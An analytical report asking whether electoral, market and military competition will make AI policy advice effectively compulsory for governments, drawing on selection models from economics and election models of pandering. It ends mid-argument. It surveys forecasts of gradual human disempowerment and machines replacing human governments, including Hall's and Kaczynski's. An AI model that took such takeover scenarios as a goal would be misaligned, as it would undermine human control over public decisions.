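# Will governments be forced to follow AI policy advice?

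## The argument that governments will have no choice but to follow AI advice

Governments take advice from economists, generals and scientists, and they are free to ignore it. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that freedom to shrink. They argue that once AI systems give better policy advice than people do, governments that reject it will lose elections, investors or wars to rivals that follow it. On this view, the law would not require governments to follow the advice, but most leaders could not bear the consequences of refusing.

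Suppose a finance minister faces a budget shortfall. Her ministry's AI system recommends ending the reduced sales tax rate on food and heating, and using part of the revenue to lower payroll taxes. The forecast shows more jobs within four years, but voters will hate the change.

If the minister goes ahead, she may only be using the system, as when her officials ask it for revenue estimates under six tax schedules and she picks one for her own reasons. She may be taking its advice, which means that she reads the case for the change, has her officials test it, and comes to think it correct. She may be deferring, which means adopting a recommendation because of who or what made it, without judging for herself that it is right. She might do this because the system has a good record and she lacks the time or ability to check. Or she may sign because refusing would do too much damage, even if she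 has gone through the reasoning and found it weak. She expects that a refusal would lose her the next election or the confidence of the people who lend to the state. Such advice is effectively compulsory, meaning that it is legally optional but those who refuse it lose office, money or security.

Deferring to AI advice is different from being compelled to follow it. A minister can adopt a tax that an AI recommends out of laziness, without any pressure, or because she is under heavy pressure, even if she privately thinks the tax is a mistake. An outsider who sees only the new tax cannot tell which happened, so a count of how often governments adopt AI recommendations is poor evidence of compulsion. Overrides, in which a person with the authority to do so decides to act against a recommendation, are more informative because they let us examine what happened afterwards to the people who made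 them.

### Published statements of the argument

The idea that competition forces machines on people is older than computers. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler described machines that cannot struggle with one another and so get men to do it for them. A man who fails to do his best for their advancement "is left behind in the race of competition". Butler was writing there about individuals, not states.

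*On Controllability of AI*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), collects warnings about how people might come to depend on machines. The most direct one about states says that once nations start to adopt machines as governments, "competition will soon render the grand old human forms obsolete". The human forms might survive as "ceremonial figureheads", as many monarchies did when their countries became democracies. Yampolskiy credits this passage to J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI*. The sentence just before it describes another way people could lose control, which is that those who try to regulate very fast and clever machines will need equally clever machines to write the laws.

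Hall did not oppose the prospect. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) argued that the US government and legal system were already a machine, because officials recognise the facts of a case and the rules then determine what follows. He thought that the liberal democracies, which ran more like autonomous machines, had done far less evil in the twentieth century than autocracies run by one man. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of the later book *Beyond AI* that the Lifeboat Foundation reprinted, he expected AIs to grow wiser and more moral than the people who made them.

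Hall's 2000 essay also contains a theory of morality that could be adapted to explain why deference to AI might benefit a society. Hall argued that societies tended to prosper and spread when their members obeyed certain rules, even against their own interest and common sense. The rules carried lessons about long-term effects that the people obeying them didn't understand; in Hall's phrase, "the codes are smarter than the people are". By analogy, a society that obeyed an AI adviser would outlast a sceptical one. But a new adviser would not have been tested over generations, as the moral codes had been.

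Yampolskiy also quotes Theodore Kaczynski, who murdered three people to get his 1995 anti-technology manifesto before the public. Kaczynski predicted that people would drift into such dependence on machines that they would have "no practical choice" but to accept all the machines' decisions. He argued that society would become too complicated for people to run, and that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. If he was right, a government could be forced to follow AI advice even without pressure from opponents, investors or enemies, and evidence about elections, markets and wars would not show whether this will happen.

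More recent writers mostly make related claims rather than this one. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls AI itself the "inevitable winner" if the present race continues, first in the economy and in people's decisions, and eventually in control of civilisation. His claim about states is narrower. He says they feel bound to join the race to build general-purpose AI because each fears that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Firms, he says, are racing to automate human labour and so capture a share of the world's annual output, about $100 trillion. Both claims concern why states and firms build AI, not whether governments will follow its advice. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher associated with the phrase "obsolescence regime", and the journalist Kelsey Piper call for a pause before anyone trains a model able "to obsolete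 humans entirely". That threshold concerns people in general, not states or firms in particular.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on deterrence between AI powers, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a country, company or person whose rivals employ superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may have "no choice but to either lose or deploy superintelligence". *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) argues that economic selection favours the firms that grow fastest, and that governments whose main role was to serve markets would automate more and more of their own decisions, "whether or not they maintained some nominal power for human policy makers". This claim is about a strict neoliberal programme, but the paper also argues that globalisation is making it ever harder to take power back from markets. *Gradual Disempowerment*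 (2025) similarly foresees sovereignty becoming merely nominal.

This argument differs from the older, simpler one that machines should govern because they would do it well. *Machine Ruling* (2015) makes the older argument, claiming that machines are stable and honest, can draw on far more information than a person can remember, and can direct many people at once, while a human manager supervises a few dozen at most. Under that argument, a country that declines machine rule loses only these benefits and is not replaced by others.

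Of these statements, only Hall's asserts outright that human governments will lose to machine ones. The others concern building AI, deploying it or depending on it, and deploying AI is very different from following its advice. A state can use AI in laboratories, tax offices and air defence while its ministers continue to override it on the budget. To show that governments will have to follow AI advice, someone has to show that leaving decisions to humans itself puts a state at a disadvantage.

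The usual argument is that governments will have to follow AI advice because humans decide too slowly. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, says he thinks militaries do not necessarily want to take humans out of the loop, but competition may push them to do so as combat outruns human reactions. The interview also includes a worry of Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that rivals might hand decisions to machines that make bad decisions but make them faster. Yampolskiy argues more generally that machines keep improving while the human brain stays as it is, so the person in a human-machine team becomes the bottleneck and the team eventually works around him. The argument from speed is persuasive for a missile attack, but it has almost no force for the finance minister,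 who can take a month to decide on her sales tax without losing anything.

Some critics distrust sweeping forecasts that AI will dissolve human institutions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* argues that such forecasts are more likely to lead smart people astray than to guide public action. The criticism is partly fair here. Hall supports his claim with an analogy to new life-forms that outcompeted old ones. His other comparison, with monarchy, fits badly, since many kings lost their power to parliaments and revolutions at home, not to better-governed neighbours. None of the statements above includes an example of a government that fell because it ignored AI advice. The prediction could still be right, though, and it can be broken into parts that can be tested against evidence.

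### Who does the punishing

The argument runs through three channels, which differ in who imposes the cost and in how much that person has to notice.

| Channel | Who punishes | What the refuser loses | What the punisher has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Voters, prompted by opposition parties and the press | Office | That results are worse than another government would have delivered |
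| Markets | Lenders, investors, firms that can move abroad | Cheap credit, investment, tax revenue | That growth or solvency will probably be worse |
| Rivalry between states | Other governments and their armed forces | Influence, territory, at the extreme the state itself | Very little: the stronger side can win without knowing why it is stronger |

In most cases these people would be reacting to results, and they would not need to know that an AI system was involved. Suppose the minister keeps the reduced rate and a neighbouring country abolishes its own. Five years later the neighbour has more jobs, and the minister's opponents campaign on the difference without having to mention the recommendation. If the ministry had published the recommendation, the opposition could have attacked her refusal on the day she made it, before any results existed.

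The channels can also push a government in opposite directions. Lenders might welcome the revenue from a tax on food while voters turn against the government for imposing it.

### Five conditions

Five things must be true for AI advice to become effectively compulsory in the way these writers describe. This breakdown is the report's own and doesn't appear in the works above.

1. The advice is better. The comparison that matters is between a government that always follows the system and one that consults it and sometimes overrides it, because a minister who refuses a recommendation has still read it. The condition fails if people with the advice in front of them can spot its mistakes often enough to do better than the system alone. It fails as well where the dispute is over ends: a forecast of jobs cannot settle how much poor households should pay for heating. And "better" has to mean better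 at whatever the punisher rewards. Work's worry about bad but fast decisions suggests that in war a state could come under pressure to copy a rival whose machines decide worse than its own officers.

2. The difference shows. A tax reform takes effect amid oil shocks, recessions abroad and a dozen other reforms, and if its contribution disappears among them, nobody can tell the government that refused from the one that was unlucky. The condition also fails if every comparable government follows similar advice, or none does, since there is then nothing to compare.

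3. Someone punishes those who refuse the advice. Voters might see the gap and forgive it, or might admire a leader who stands up to a machine. Lenders might care about the deficit and be indifferent to how the minister closes it. A state with no hostile neighbour can govern badly for a long time.

4. The punishment comes in time to matter. The minister's system promises jobs in four years. If she faces an election in two, she pays for the tax before anyone sees the jobs, and the gain may go to her successor. Refusing is then the safer course for her, even if it is worse for the country.

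5. Rivals cannot agree to hold back. Aguirre thinks that they can. He proposes that governments count the computing power that goes into AI, cap it, impose strict liability on the most dangerous systems and regulate by tiers of risk, and he considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. If he is right, states could keep the strongest advisers from existing and the first condition would weaken too. An agreement to go on overriding the advisers that already exist would be much harder to police. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot easily establish whether a cabinet exercised its own judgement.

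The argument needs all five conditions to hold, which makes it more fragile than it sounds. For illustration, if each condition had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all five holding would be about one in three. The conditions can also be met to different degrees, and they could hold for some kinds of decisions but not others. A government might have little real choice about how it intercepts missiles but plenty about how it taxes food.

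### Selection and anticipation

Pressure of this kind can work on governments in two ways. The first is selection, in which a population changes because some members disappear or shrink, not because any of them change their minds. Ministers who refuse the advice lose their seats, and countries that refuse it grow poorer or lose wars, so eventually most of the remaining governments follow it. The second is anticipation, in which leaders comply because they expect to be removed if they refuse. Hall's account of moral codes contains early versions of both. He wrote that groups conquer and are subjugated, but that people also imitate successful groups, so a code can spread without its rivals dying out.

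Selection works only if some governments actually refuse AI advice and suffer for it, with enough time for the losses to add up. Formal models of selection are useful for studying this process. Anticipation requires only a belief that those who refuse will suffer. A finance minister who has never seen a colleague lose office for ignoring an AI system may still comply because her party's strategists, or the company that sold her the system, assure her that somebody soon will. Governments could therefore behave as if the second, third and fourth conditions were true even if all three were false. The race that Aguirre describes is an example of anticipation, since states are driven into it by fear of what a rival might do.

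When leaders comply because they expect to suffer for refusing, compliance can spread much faster than it would through selection. It should also be easier to reverse, because one prominent leader who overrode the advice and thrived would give the others reason to reconsider. But this kind of compliance is hard to detect. If every leader complies early, nobody suffers for refusing, and the record looks the same as if leaders had followed the advice because they agreed with it.

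### What pushes the other way

Voter distrust and bureaucratic inertia could keep governments from being forced to follow AI advice. Distrust weakens the third condition and may reverse it, because people who dislike a machine setting their taxes can vote the minister out for deferring to it, and a higher price for bread gives them another reason to do so. Inertia weakens the pressure that comes from comparing governments. If every ministry takes a decade to build AI into its procedures, a government that refuses does not fall behind, at least until one country moves faster than the rest.

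Law can make it harder for governments to follow AI advice. A statute may require a named official to use her own judgement and give her own reasons, so deferring to the AI would break the law. But legislatures face the same competitive pressure and can rewrite the statute, and a later law might require ministers to justify every decision to override the AI.

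## Theory: when competition removes those who ignore better advice

In the 1950s, economists were arguing about whether firms maximise their profits. Critics pointed out that managers have neither the information nor the tools for the calculations. Several economists replied that it made no difference how managers decided, because firms whose choices were too far from the most profitable ones would lose money and close. The claim that competition will force governments to follow AI advice has the same form. Economists have since formalised the original argument mathematically and found that it depends on more conditions than its first defenders thought.

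### The argument about firms

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long everybody still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight, though they had none. Alchian argued that firms are in the same position. Only those that make profits survive, whatever their managers intended.

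But in Alchian's account, a firm can survive without making the largest possible profit. It needs only to make some profit and do better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, which somebody wins even if all the runners are slow. Similarly, an AI adviser would not have to be brilliant to give a government an advantage over its rivals. A government that ignored the adviser would also be safe as long as its rivals were governing poorly.

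He also gave luck a large role. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. So a firm may have lasted a century by chance, and nobody can tell without knowing how many firms started out. Likewise, a country that followed its AI system's advice and thrived might just have been lucky.

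Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) recounts his argument that a business that happened to act like a rational, well-informed maximiser would prosper and expand, while one that did not would lose resources and could survive only with outside help. He concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximised. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolutionary theories of strategy notes that Alchian had promised only relatively superior outcomes, not the best ones.

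Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined what would have to be true for Friedman's conclusion to follow. He and Richard Nelson later built a model in which firms grow by reinvesting their earnings and the profit maximisers take over, though they warned that the most profitable way of deciding might change with market conditions. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that the model holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology. When they let prices respond to what firms did, they found that inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones.

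*Selection in asset markets* lists four issues that Nelson and Winter raised about selection among firms: variety (some firm must already be using the good method), behavioural continuity (firms must stick to the methods that made them successful), limited path dependence (early bad luck must not eliminate firms that would have won later) and profit-induced growth (firms that do well must grow). All four are worth asking about governments.

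Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm maximising its owners' expected dividends will eventually fail. It pays out so much that its reserves never rise above a certain level, and sooner or later a run of losses exhausts them. Firms that hold back more cash earn their owners less on average but are more likely to survive. A government that followed an AI system whose advice was best on average could therefore be more exposed to ruin than one that followed a cautious minister.

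### Investors who bet against each other

The sharpest results concern investors, because an investor's wealth reflects how good her past decisions were. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) summarises 1992 work by Blume and Easley on investors who all save by the same rule. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of the next period's outcome end up with all the wealth. If nobody invests that way, the winners are not necessarily the best forecasters.

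Sandroni then showed that if investors are equally patient and some forecast correctly, only those with correct expectations survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to a broad class of economies with complete markets, where people can buy and sell a claim on every possible future event, so anyone who thinks others have misjudged the odds can bet against them. Provided that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits, an investor's survival depends on her beliefs and patience, not her appetite for risk.

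This happens because investors with different beliefs trade. Each sells claims on events she considers unlikely and buys claims on events she expects. Over a long enough period, events turn out as the accurate investor expected, and the others have sold her the claims that pay out.

The following example is like those Blume and Easley work through in their 2008 survey. An event happens in each round with probability 0.6. Ana believes the correct figure, and Ben believes 0.5. Both have logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them, so they divide their stakes in proportion to their beliefs. They start with $100 each and, to keep the arithmetic simple, reinvest everything.

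Ana puts $60 on the event and $40 against it, and Ben puts $50 on each. The $200 goes to whoever backed the right side, in proportion to their stakes. If the event happens, Ana collects about $109 and Ben $91, so she has 1.2 times as much as he does. If it doesn't happen, she collects $89 and he collects $111, and she has 0.8 times as much. In every later round, too, the ratio of her wealth to his is multiplied by 1.2 or by 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

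0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020 per round.

This number is the relative entropy of Ben's belief, which measures how far his belief is from the true probabilities. At this pace the ratio doubles in about 34 rounds and reaches about 7.5 after 100. In the limit Ana owns everything, and the price of a claim that pays $1 if the event happens rises from 55 cents to 60.

Despite her advantage, Ben may be ahead by luck even after many rounds. The probability that he is ahead is about 37% after ten rounds and about 18% after 100.

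The pace also depends heavily on how wrong the rival is:

| What the rival believes (truth: 0.6) | Relative entropy per round | Rounds until the ratio doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.192 | about 4 |
| 0.50 | 0.020 | about 34 |
| 0.55 | 0.005 | about 136 |

Halving Ben's error makes the process roughly four times slower. This matters for AI advice because the government at risk is usually one that reads the recommendations and overrides a few of them. Its judgements will mostly be close to the system's, and selection against small differences is very slow.

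A patient investor can outlast a more accurate one. Blume and Easley measure this with a survival index, the logarithm of an investor's discount factor (how much she values consumption tomorrow relative to today) minus the relative entropy of her beliefs. Anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything. With logarithmic utility, the discount factor is also the share of wealth that an investor keeps invested, so Ben can make up for his error by reinvesting about 2% more than Ana each round. If Ana reinvests 95% of her wealth, Ben keeps pace by reinvesting about 97% of his. If he reinvests more than that, he ends up with everything, and the price settles at 50 cents even though Ana was right.

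If nobody holds the correct belief and everyone is equally patient, the wealth still goes to whoever is closest to it, which can make the market less accurate. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that selecting the most accurate person loses the benefit of averaging opposite errors. Suppose Ana leaves and Ben's only opponent is Carl, who believes 0.7. While Ben and Carl are equally rich, the price is 60 cents, which is exactly right. But Ben's belief is slightly closer to the truth by relative entropy, so he gradually takes Carl's money and the price drifts to 50 cents. Governments that all converged on the best AI adviser could lose accuracy in the same way.

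### How investors with worse beliefs survive

The result can reverse when people cannot bet on everything, as is the case in many real markets. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey gives an example with only one asset, which doubles an investor's money each period. One investor knows this, while an optimist wrongly believes that the asset will triple his money and therefore saves more. They start with equal wealth, but after ten periods the accurate investor has less than 2% of their combined wealth. She knows that the optimist is wrong, but she cannot profit from his mistake because nobody sells a claim that would let her bet against him.

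Governments are almost always in her position. If neighbouring countries adopt a foolish tax, the finance minister cannot bet against it and profit when it fails. She gains only if firms or workers move to her country, or if the neighbours become weaker rivals.

Investors with wrong beliefs might also survive by taking more risk. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in 1991 that "noise traders", people who trade on worthless information, can survive. In their model these traders underestimate the risk of individual assets, hold too much of them, and earn higher average returns as a result. Most noise traders fall behind, but a lucky few get rich fast enough to raise the group's share of wealth.

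Blume and Easley have two objections to this argument. The first is that the model fixes prices from outside, so nobody is really trading against the noise traders. The second is that the argument holds only if there are infinitely many traders. To illustrate the second, suppose a million gamblers, far more reckless than De Long's traders, each toss their own coin, which lands heads with probability 0.6. They stake everything on heads every time at double or nothing, for an average return of 20% a round. After ten rounds about 6,000 of them still have money, each with 1,024 times the original stake, and the group as a whole is about six times richer than when it began. By the thirty-fifth round, almost certainly all of them have lost everything.

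Blume and Easley are right about the long run, but their result may take too long to matter in politics. Over the first ten rounds the gamblers as a group do extremely well, and a government that bet heavily on overconfident advice could outperform its careful neighbours for a minister's entire career.

Kogan, Ross and colleagues looked for the most general conditions under which markets eliminate poor forecasters. They found that this happens if either the economy's resources or investors' relative risk aversion (their dislike of gambling a given share of their wealth) stays within fixed limits, and that the result cannot be extended much further. In an earlier paper, *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2006), the same four economists showed that traders with wrong beliefs can go on influencing prices even as their share of total wealth shrinks towards zero. Similarly,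 a political party that campaigned against AI advice might never win office and still frighten the governing party into overriding that advice.

### Badly run firms that last

Competition removes poor decision-makers too slowly to make firms in the same industry about equally efficient. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Less productive plants do close more often, so there is some selection, but very large gaps remain.

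For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen's team interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each firm on 18 practices, such as setting targets and tracking output. Better-managed firms were more productive and more likely to survive, yet there was a long tail of very badly managed ones. Bloom and Van Reenen attributed about half of this tail to weak competition and to family firms that passed control to the eldest son.

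These findings are closely relevant to AI advice because the firms in the tail were also ignoring better advice. Consultants will teach target-setting to anyone who pays. Many of these firms stayed in business without it even though competitors could take their customers at any time, which is a more direct threat than most governments face.

### From firms to governments

Ana's small advantage made her rich because each gain increased her next stake. Governments' gains seldom compound like this. A state that manages its economy well will have more tax revenue, and may attract migrants and investment, but it does not take over the territory of a state that manages badly. A party that wins an election by a landslide gets the same office, for the same term, as one that wins narrowly. Without compounding, governments that make better decisions can still get better results, but they don't displace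 those that make worse ones.

The rounds are also slow. If each four-year term counted as one round of the example, Ana's wealth would take nearly 140 years to reach twice Ben's. After ten terms, or forty years, the government with the worse judgement would still be ahead more than a third of the time. Against a rival whose estimate was 0.55, the doubling would take over five centuries. These figures are illustrations of how the process scales, not predictions about real states, but the process is far too slow to worry a minister who faces an election in two years.

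But a term can contain many rounds. A tax office chooses thousands of returns to audit every year and learns fairly soon which audits were worthwhile. If a ministry made thirty independent decisions like Ana's bets each year, and their results accumulated, the doubling would take little more than a year. Selection should therefore be strongest for routine decisions with quick, measurable results, and weakest for the rare, disputed ones that take up most of a cabinet's time. The theory fits best where the state itself invests, for example through a fund that trades in world markets.

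Some of Alchian's travellers found the right road because there were thousands of them. There are only about 200 states, and most elections offer voters a handful of serious parties. If every party relied on the same AI system through the same civil service, their attitudes to its advice would not differ, so selection could not favour the parties that followed it. Luck also matters more with so few competitors, because one oil discovery or banking crisis can outweigh decades of slightly better budgets.

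States can also survive on resources that firms lack. Friedman accepted that a failing business could survive with outside help, but he treated this as the exception. For a government it is normal, because it can raise taxes, borrow, and in many cases print its own currency. The finance minister can keep her reduced rate on food for years if her country has little debt. A country that invests more than its neighbours can also survive somewhat worse decisions, as Ben could with his higher savings rate.

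When a government falls, the state normally survives. Voters replace the minister's party, and her successor inherits the same ministry, debts and AI system. Governments lose office much more often than states disappear, but losing office is a less precise punishment for ignoring better advice, because voters choose between parties on many issues at once. For elections to favour parties that follow AI advice, parties would have to differ in how they treat it and keep to their approach once in office. A party that won by promising to follow the system might start overriding it at the first unpopular recommendation.

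The results for investors also depend on treating the path of the economy as given. Thomas Norman, an economist at Oxford, observes that the standard models do this, although people's choices change that path in many plausible settings. Ana and Ben have no effect on the probability they bet on, but a government often affects the outcome being forecast. If it rejects a forecast that its car industry will decline and spends heavily to support the industry, the industry may survive, and the spending may or may not have been worth it. The record then doesn't clearly show who forecast better.

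Competition can also change behaviour without removing anyone, through imitation. Alchian thought that firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, especially when they cannot tell what caused the success, and that conventions such as standard price mark-ups arise in this way. Copying also protects decision-makers from the blame they would face for a failed innovation, which looks "inexcusable". A minister who followed the same AI advice as neighbouring governments would have the same protection if it went wrong. Since imitators copy apparent success, the practice could spread even if the advice was no better than the minister's own judgement.

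Blume and Easley left imitation out of their models, partly because they thought economists had little to say about it yet, but they suggested when it should matter most. On a busy stock exchange, money changes hands faster than people learn from one another, so shifts in wealth drive the outcome. In a small, slow market, such as the one for houses in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from each other faster than they trade, and habits then spread more like an infection. Governments resemble the house sellers in this respect, so if deference to AI advice becomes widespread among them, it will probably spread by copying, long before competition could have removed the governments that refused.

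## Theory: when elections reward a leader for following advice

Formal models of elections show that voters may not punish a leader whose refusal of good AI advice leaves them worse off. If voters are unlikely to see the results before they vote, a leader can improve her chances of re-election by rejecting advice that she believes.

### Why leaders choose policies they think are wrong

Political scientists use "pandering" to mean choosing the policy voters already favour over the one the leader has reason to think better. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts modelled it in 2001, and *Agency Problems in Political Science* (Devdariani 2022) extends their model. The players are a leader, a challenger and a voter who represents the electorate. The leader must choose between two policies. The popular policy is the one the voter thinks is more likely to work, but the leader has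 private information about which one will. Competent leaders have better information than incompetent ones, and the voter cannot directly observe whether the leader is competent.

The leader makes a decision. The voter sees it, may or may not learn whether it worked, and then picks the leader or the challenger. The winner will make another decision, so the voter wants whoever is more likely to be competent.

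The popular policy is usually the right one, so competent leaders choose it more often than incompetent ones do. Voters therefore see a leader who picks it as competent before any results arrive, but doubt the competence of one who picks the unpopular policy until it succeeds. A Stanford Graduate School of Business account of the model (2011) calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof". If the results will probably come after the election, the leader is safer with the popular policy even when she thinks it is wrong.

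A leader gains from pandering only if it could change who wins. One far ahead of her challenger can survive an unpopular choice, and one far behind needs a visible success to have any chance, so both do best by acting on their information. American presidents seem to behave this way. Canes-Wrone and Shotts found that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions, according to Newswise, a press-release service. So a minister in a close race would have the strongest motive to override good but unpopular AI advice.

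Leaders in this model differ in competence. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Maskin and Tirole assumed instead that they differ in their aims. Every official knows which policy is right for voters. Most want that policy, but some want the opposite one, and voters cannot tell who is who. The official chooses a policy, voters learn with probability q whether she chose correctly, and then they keep or replace her. Officials want to stay in office, but they also care about their legacy, meaning that they want to put their preferred policy into effect themselves.

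Take an official who knows that the unpopular policy is right and wants to adopt it. Suppose voters go by results if they learn them, and otherwise keep only officials who chose the popular policy. Count the satisfaction of making her preferred choice as 1, and let δ be the value to her of another term. If she does what she thinks right, she gets 1 + δq, because she survives only if voters learn the results. If she panders, she gets δ(1 − q), because she survives only if they don't. She panders when

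δ(1 − 2q) > 1.

If another term is worth twice as much to her as making the right choice now, she panders when q is below 25%. If it is worth ten times as much, the limit rises to 45%, but it never reaches 50%, however much she wants to keep her job. When δq exceeds 1, there is an equilibrium in which even officials with the wrong aims choose the right policy, because they fear that voters will find out if they don't.

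Maskin and Tirole also considered officials who must spend time or money to find out which policy is right. Officials facing re-election have less reason than appointed ones to do this research, since they may not dare to act on what they learn, and more reason to pay for opinion polls. A good AI adviser would make the right policy easy to discover, which would remove one cause of bad decisions, but a minister who knows the right policy can still pander to voters.

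### An example with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The finance minister can keep the reduced tax rate on food and heating (policy A) or abolish it (policy B). Voters think A is right with probability 0.7. Her AI system, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, recommends B. The probability that B is right is then

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79.

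If voters learn the results by polling day, they re-elect a minister who was right and remove one who was wrong. If they don't, she has a 60% chance of re-election after A and a 40% chance after B. With q again the probability that voters learn the results in time, her chances are

- after B: 0.79q + 0.40(1 − q)
- after A: 0.21q + 0.60(1 − q).

Following the AI gives her a better chance of re-election than refusing only if q is above about 25%. Since the new jobs may arrive only after the next election, q could easily be lower. If q is 10%, her chance of re-election is 56% if she refuses and 44% if she follows.

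A more accurate AI lowers the threshold, but only up to a point:

| How often the AI is right | Chance that B is right | Following pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 56% | 62% |
| 80% | 63% | 43% |
| 90% | 79% | 25% |
| 100% | 100% | 17% |

Even with a perfect adviser, the minister does better by refusing the advice if voters have less than a one-in-six chance of seeing the results, because B is still unpopular. If her chances of re-election when voters don't see the results were 70% after A and 30% after B, voters' chance of seeing them would have to exceed about 40% with the original AI, or 29% with a perfect one, before following the advice helped her. Better AI could therefore fail to create electoral pressure for reforms that voters strongly dislike and that take years to show results.

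Following the advice can also be the better choice without being effectively compulsory. When q is 50%, refusing cuts the minister's chance of re-election from 60% to 40%, which many politicians would accept to keep a policy they care about. If voters were certain to learn the results, refusing would cut her chance from 79% to 21%, and most would find that hard to accept.

The example assumes that voters are equally likely to learn the truth after either choice, but often they aren't. For example, when a minister keeps an existing tax, nobody sees what the reform would have done. If voters could never discover that A was a mistake, following the advice would help a leader win re-election only if voters had at least a 51% chance of learning the results of B.

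Voters' habits can widen this difference. Devdariani extended the 2001 model to let voters decide when to make the effort to find out whether a policy worked. When finding out takes moderate effort, they generally try harder after an unpopular policy than after a popular one. This can help a leader who follows good but unpopular advice, since voters are more likely to discover that she was right. But it can also lead a leader who is already ahead to choose the popular policy because it attracts less scrutiny.

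Voters find it even harder to learn a policy's results when they judge it by their own living standards, which also depend on events outside the government's control. Devdariani gives the example of Georgia, where the currency fell sharply from late 2014 and many people with dollar loans struggled to repay them. Voters turned against the ruling party, although it could have done little to stop the fall. In a second extension of the model, the leader sees such a shock coming and voters cannot separate its effects from those of her policy. If the shock is very large, whether good or bad, her policy has no effect on whether she wins, so she does what she thinks best. She panders only when the shock is medium-sized. A finance minister who expected a deep recession would have little electoral reason either to follow the AI or to override it.

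### Comparing one government with another

The minister could blame a poor result on a recession, but that would be harder if a neighbouring country did better in the same recession. Economists call it yardstick competition when voters judge their government by comparing its results with those of other governments.

Besley and Case (1992) modelled this in *Incumbent Behavior*, a working paper on American state taxes. Politicians know what public services cost, but voters don't. Good politicians charge taxpayers the true cost, while bad ones add something for themselves. In each state, the politician sees whether costs have risen or fallen and sets a tax. Voters then see the tax and decide whether to re-elect her, knowing that a replacement might also be bad. They keep her if the tax is below a certain level, so a bad politician may take less than she would like in order to stay below it.

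Suppose that costs in two neighbouring states always rise and fall together. If one state raises its tax by more than costs in the other seem to justify, its voters know that their politician is bad. In the simplest version of the model, where politicians don't adjust their behaviour to win votes, a bad politician can then be re-elected only if the neighbouring one is bad too. If 30% of politicians are bad, comparing the states makes voters 70% less likely to re-elect a bad one.

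A leader who overrides good AI advice is in a similar position to the bad politician, and is exposed once a neighbouring government follows the advice and does visibly better. But comparison does not always improve behaviour. In the version of Besley and Case's model where politicians can adjust taxes to win votes, comparison with a low-tax neighbour makes some bad politicians in high-cost states give up on re-election and take as much as they can. Likewise, a minister who expected the comparison to lose her the election anyway would have no electoral reason to follow advice she disliked.

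To test the model, Besley and Case used data on elections for governor in 48 American states between 1960 and 1989. Governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose office, but less so if neighbouring states had also raised theirs. When they estimated voting and tax-setting together, an equal rise in neighbouring states almost cancelled the damage. But those estimates are imprecise. In both sets of tax data they used, the effects of a state's own taxes and of its neighbours' taxes were less than twice their standard errors, so they fail a common test for ruling out chance.

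States also tended to raise taxes when their neighbours did. For each extra dollar of tax in neighbouring states, a state's own taxes rose by an estimated 7 to 65 cents, depending on the data and the method. This copying could have other causes, such as fear of losing firms to a state with lower taxes. Besley and Case acknowledged that voters might also have their own idea of a reasonable tax increase, which the neighbours' increases merely happen to track. In the published version, Besley and Case (1995) describe the results as "encouraging" for their theory, which seems fair.

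### Do voters compare countries?

To compare governments that followed AI advice with ones that rejected it, voters would often have to look to other countries, which they know less about. Kayser and Peress (2012), in *Benchmarking across Borders*, examined elections in a wide variety of democracies. They split economic growth into an international part, which countries share, and a domestic part, which is how much better or worse a country does than the others. Voters rewarded and punished governments more for the domestic part, and its effect on the vote was up to twice that of national growth as a whole.

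Few voters follow foreign growth figures, but Kayser and Peress's tests suggest that journalists make the comparison for them by reporting the economy as good or bad relative to conditions abroad. So a neighbouring country's success might put pressure on a minister even if her voters know nothing about it, provided that reporters do.

Vincent Arel-Bundock, André Blais and Ruth Dassonneville later disputed this evidence. Their objection is easiest to see by writing out the equation:

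vote = a × (national growth − growth abroad) + b × growth abroad

This is the same as

vote = a × national growth + (b − a) × growth abroad.

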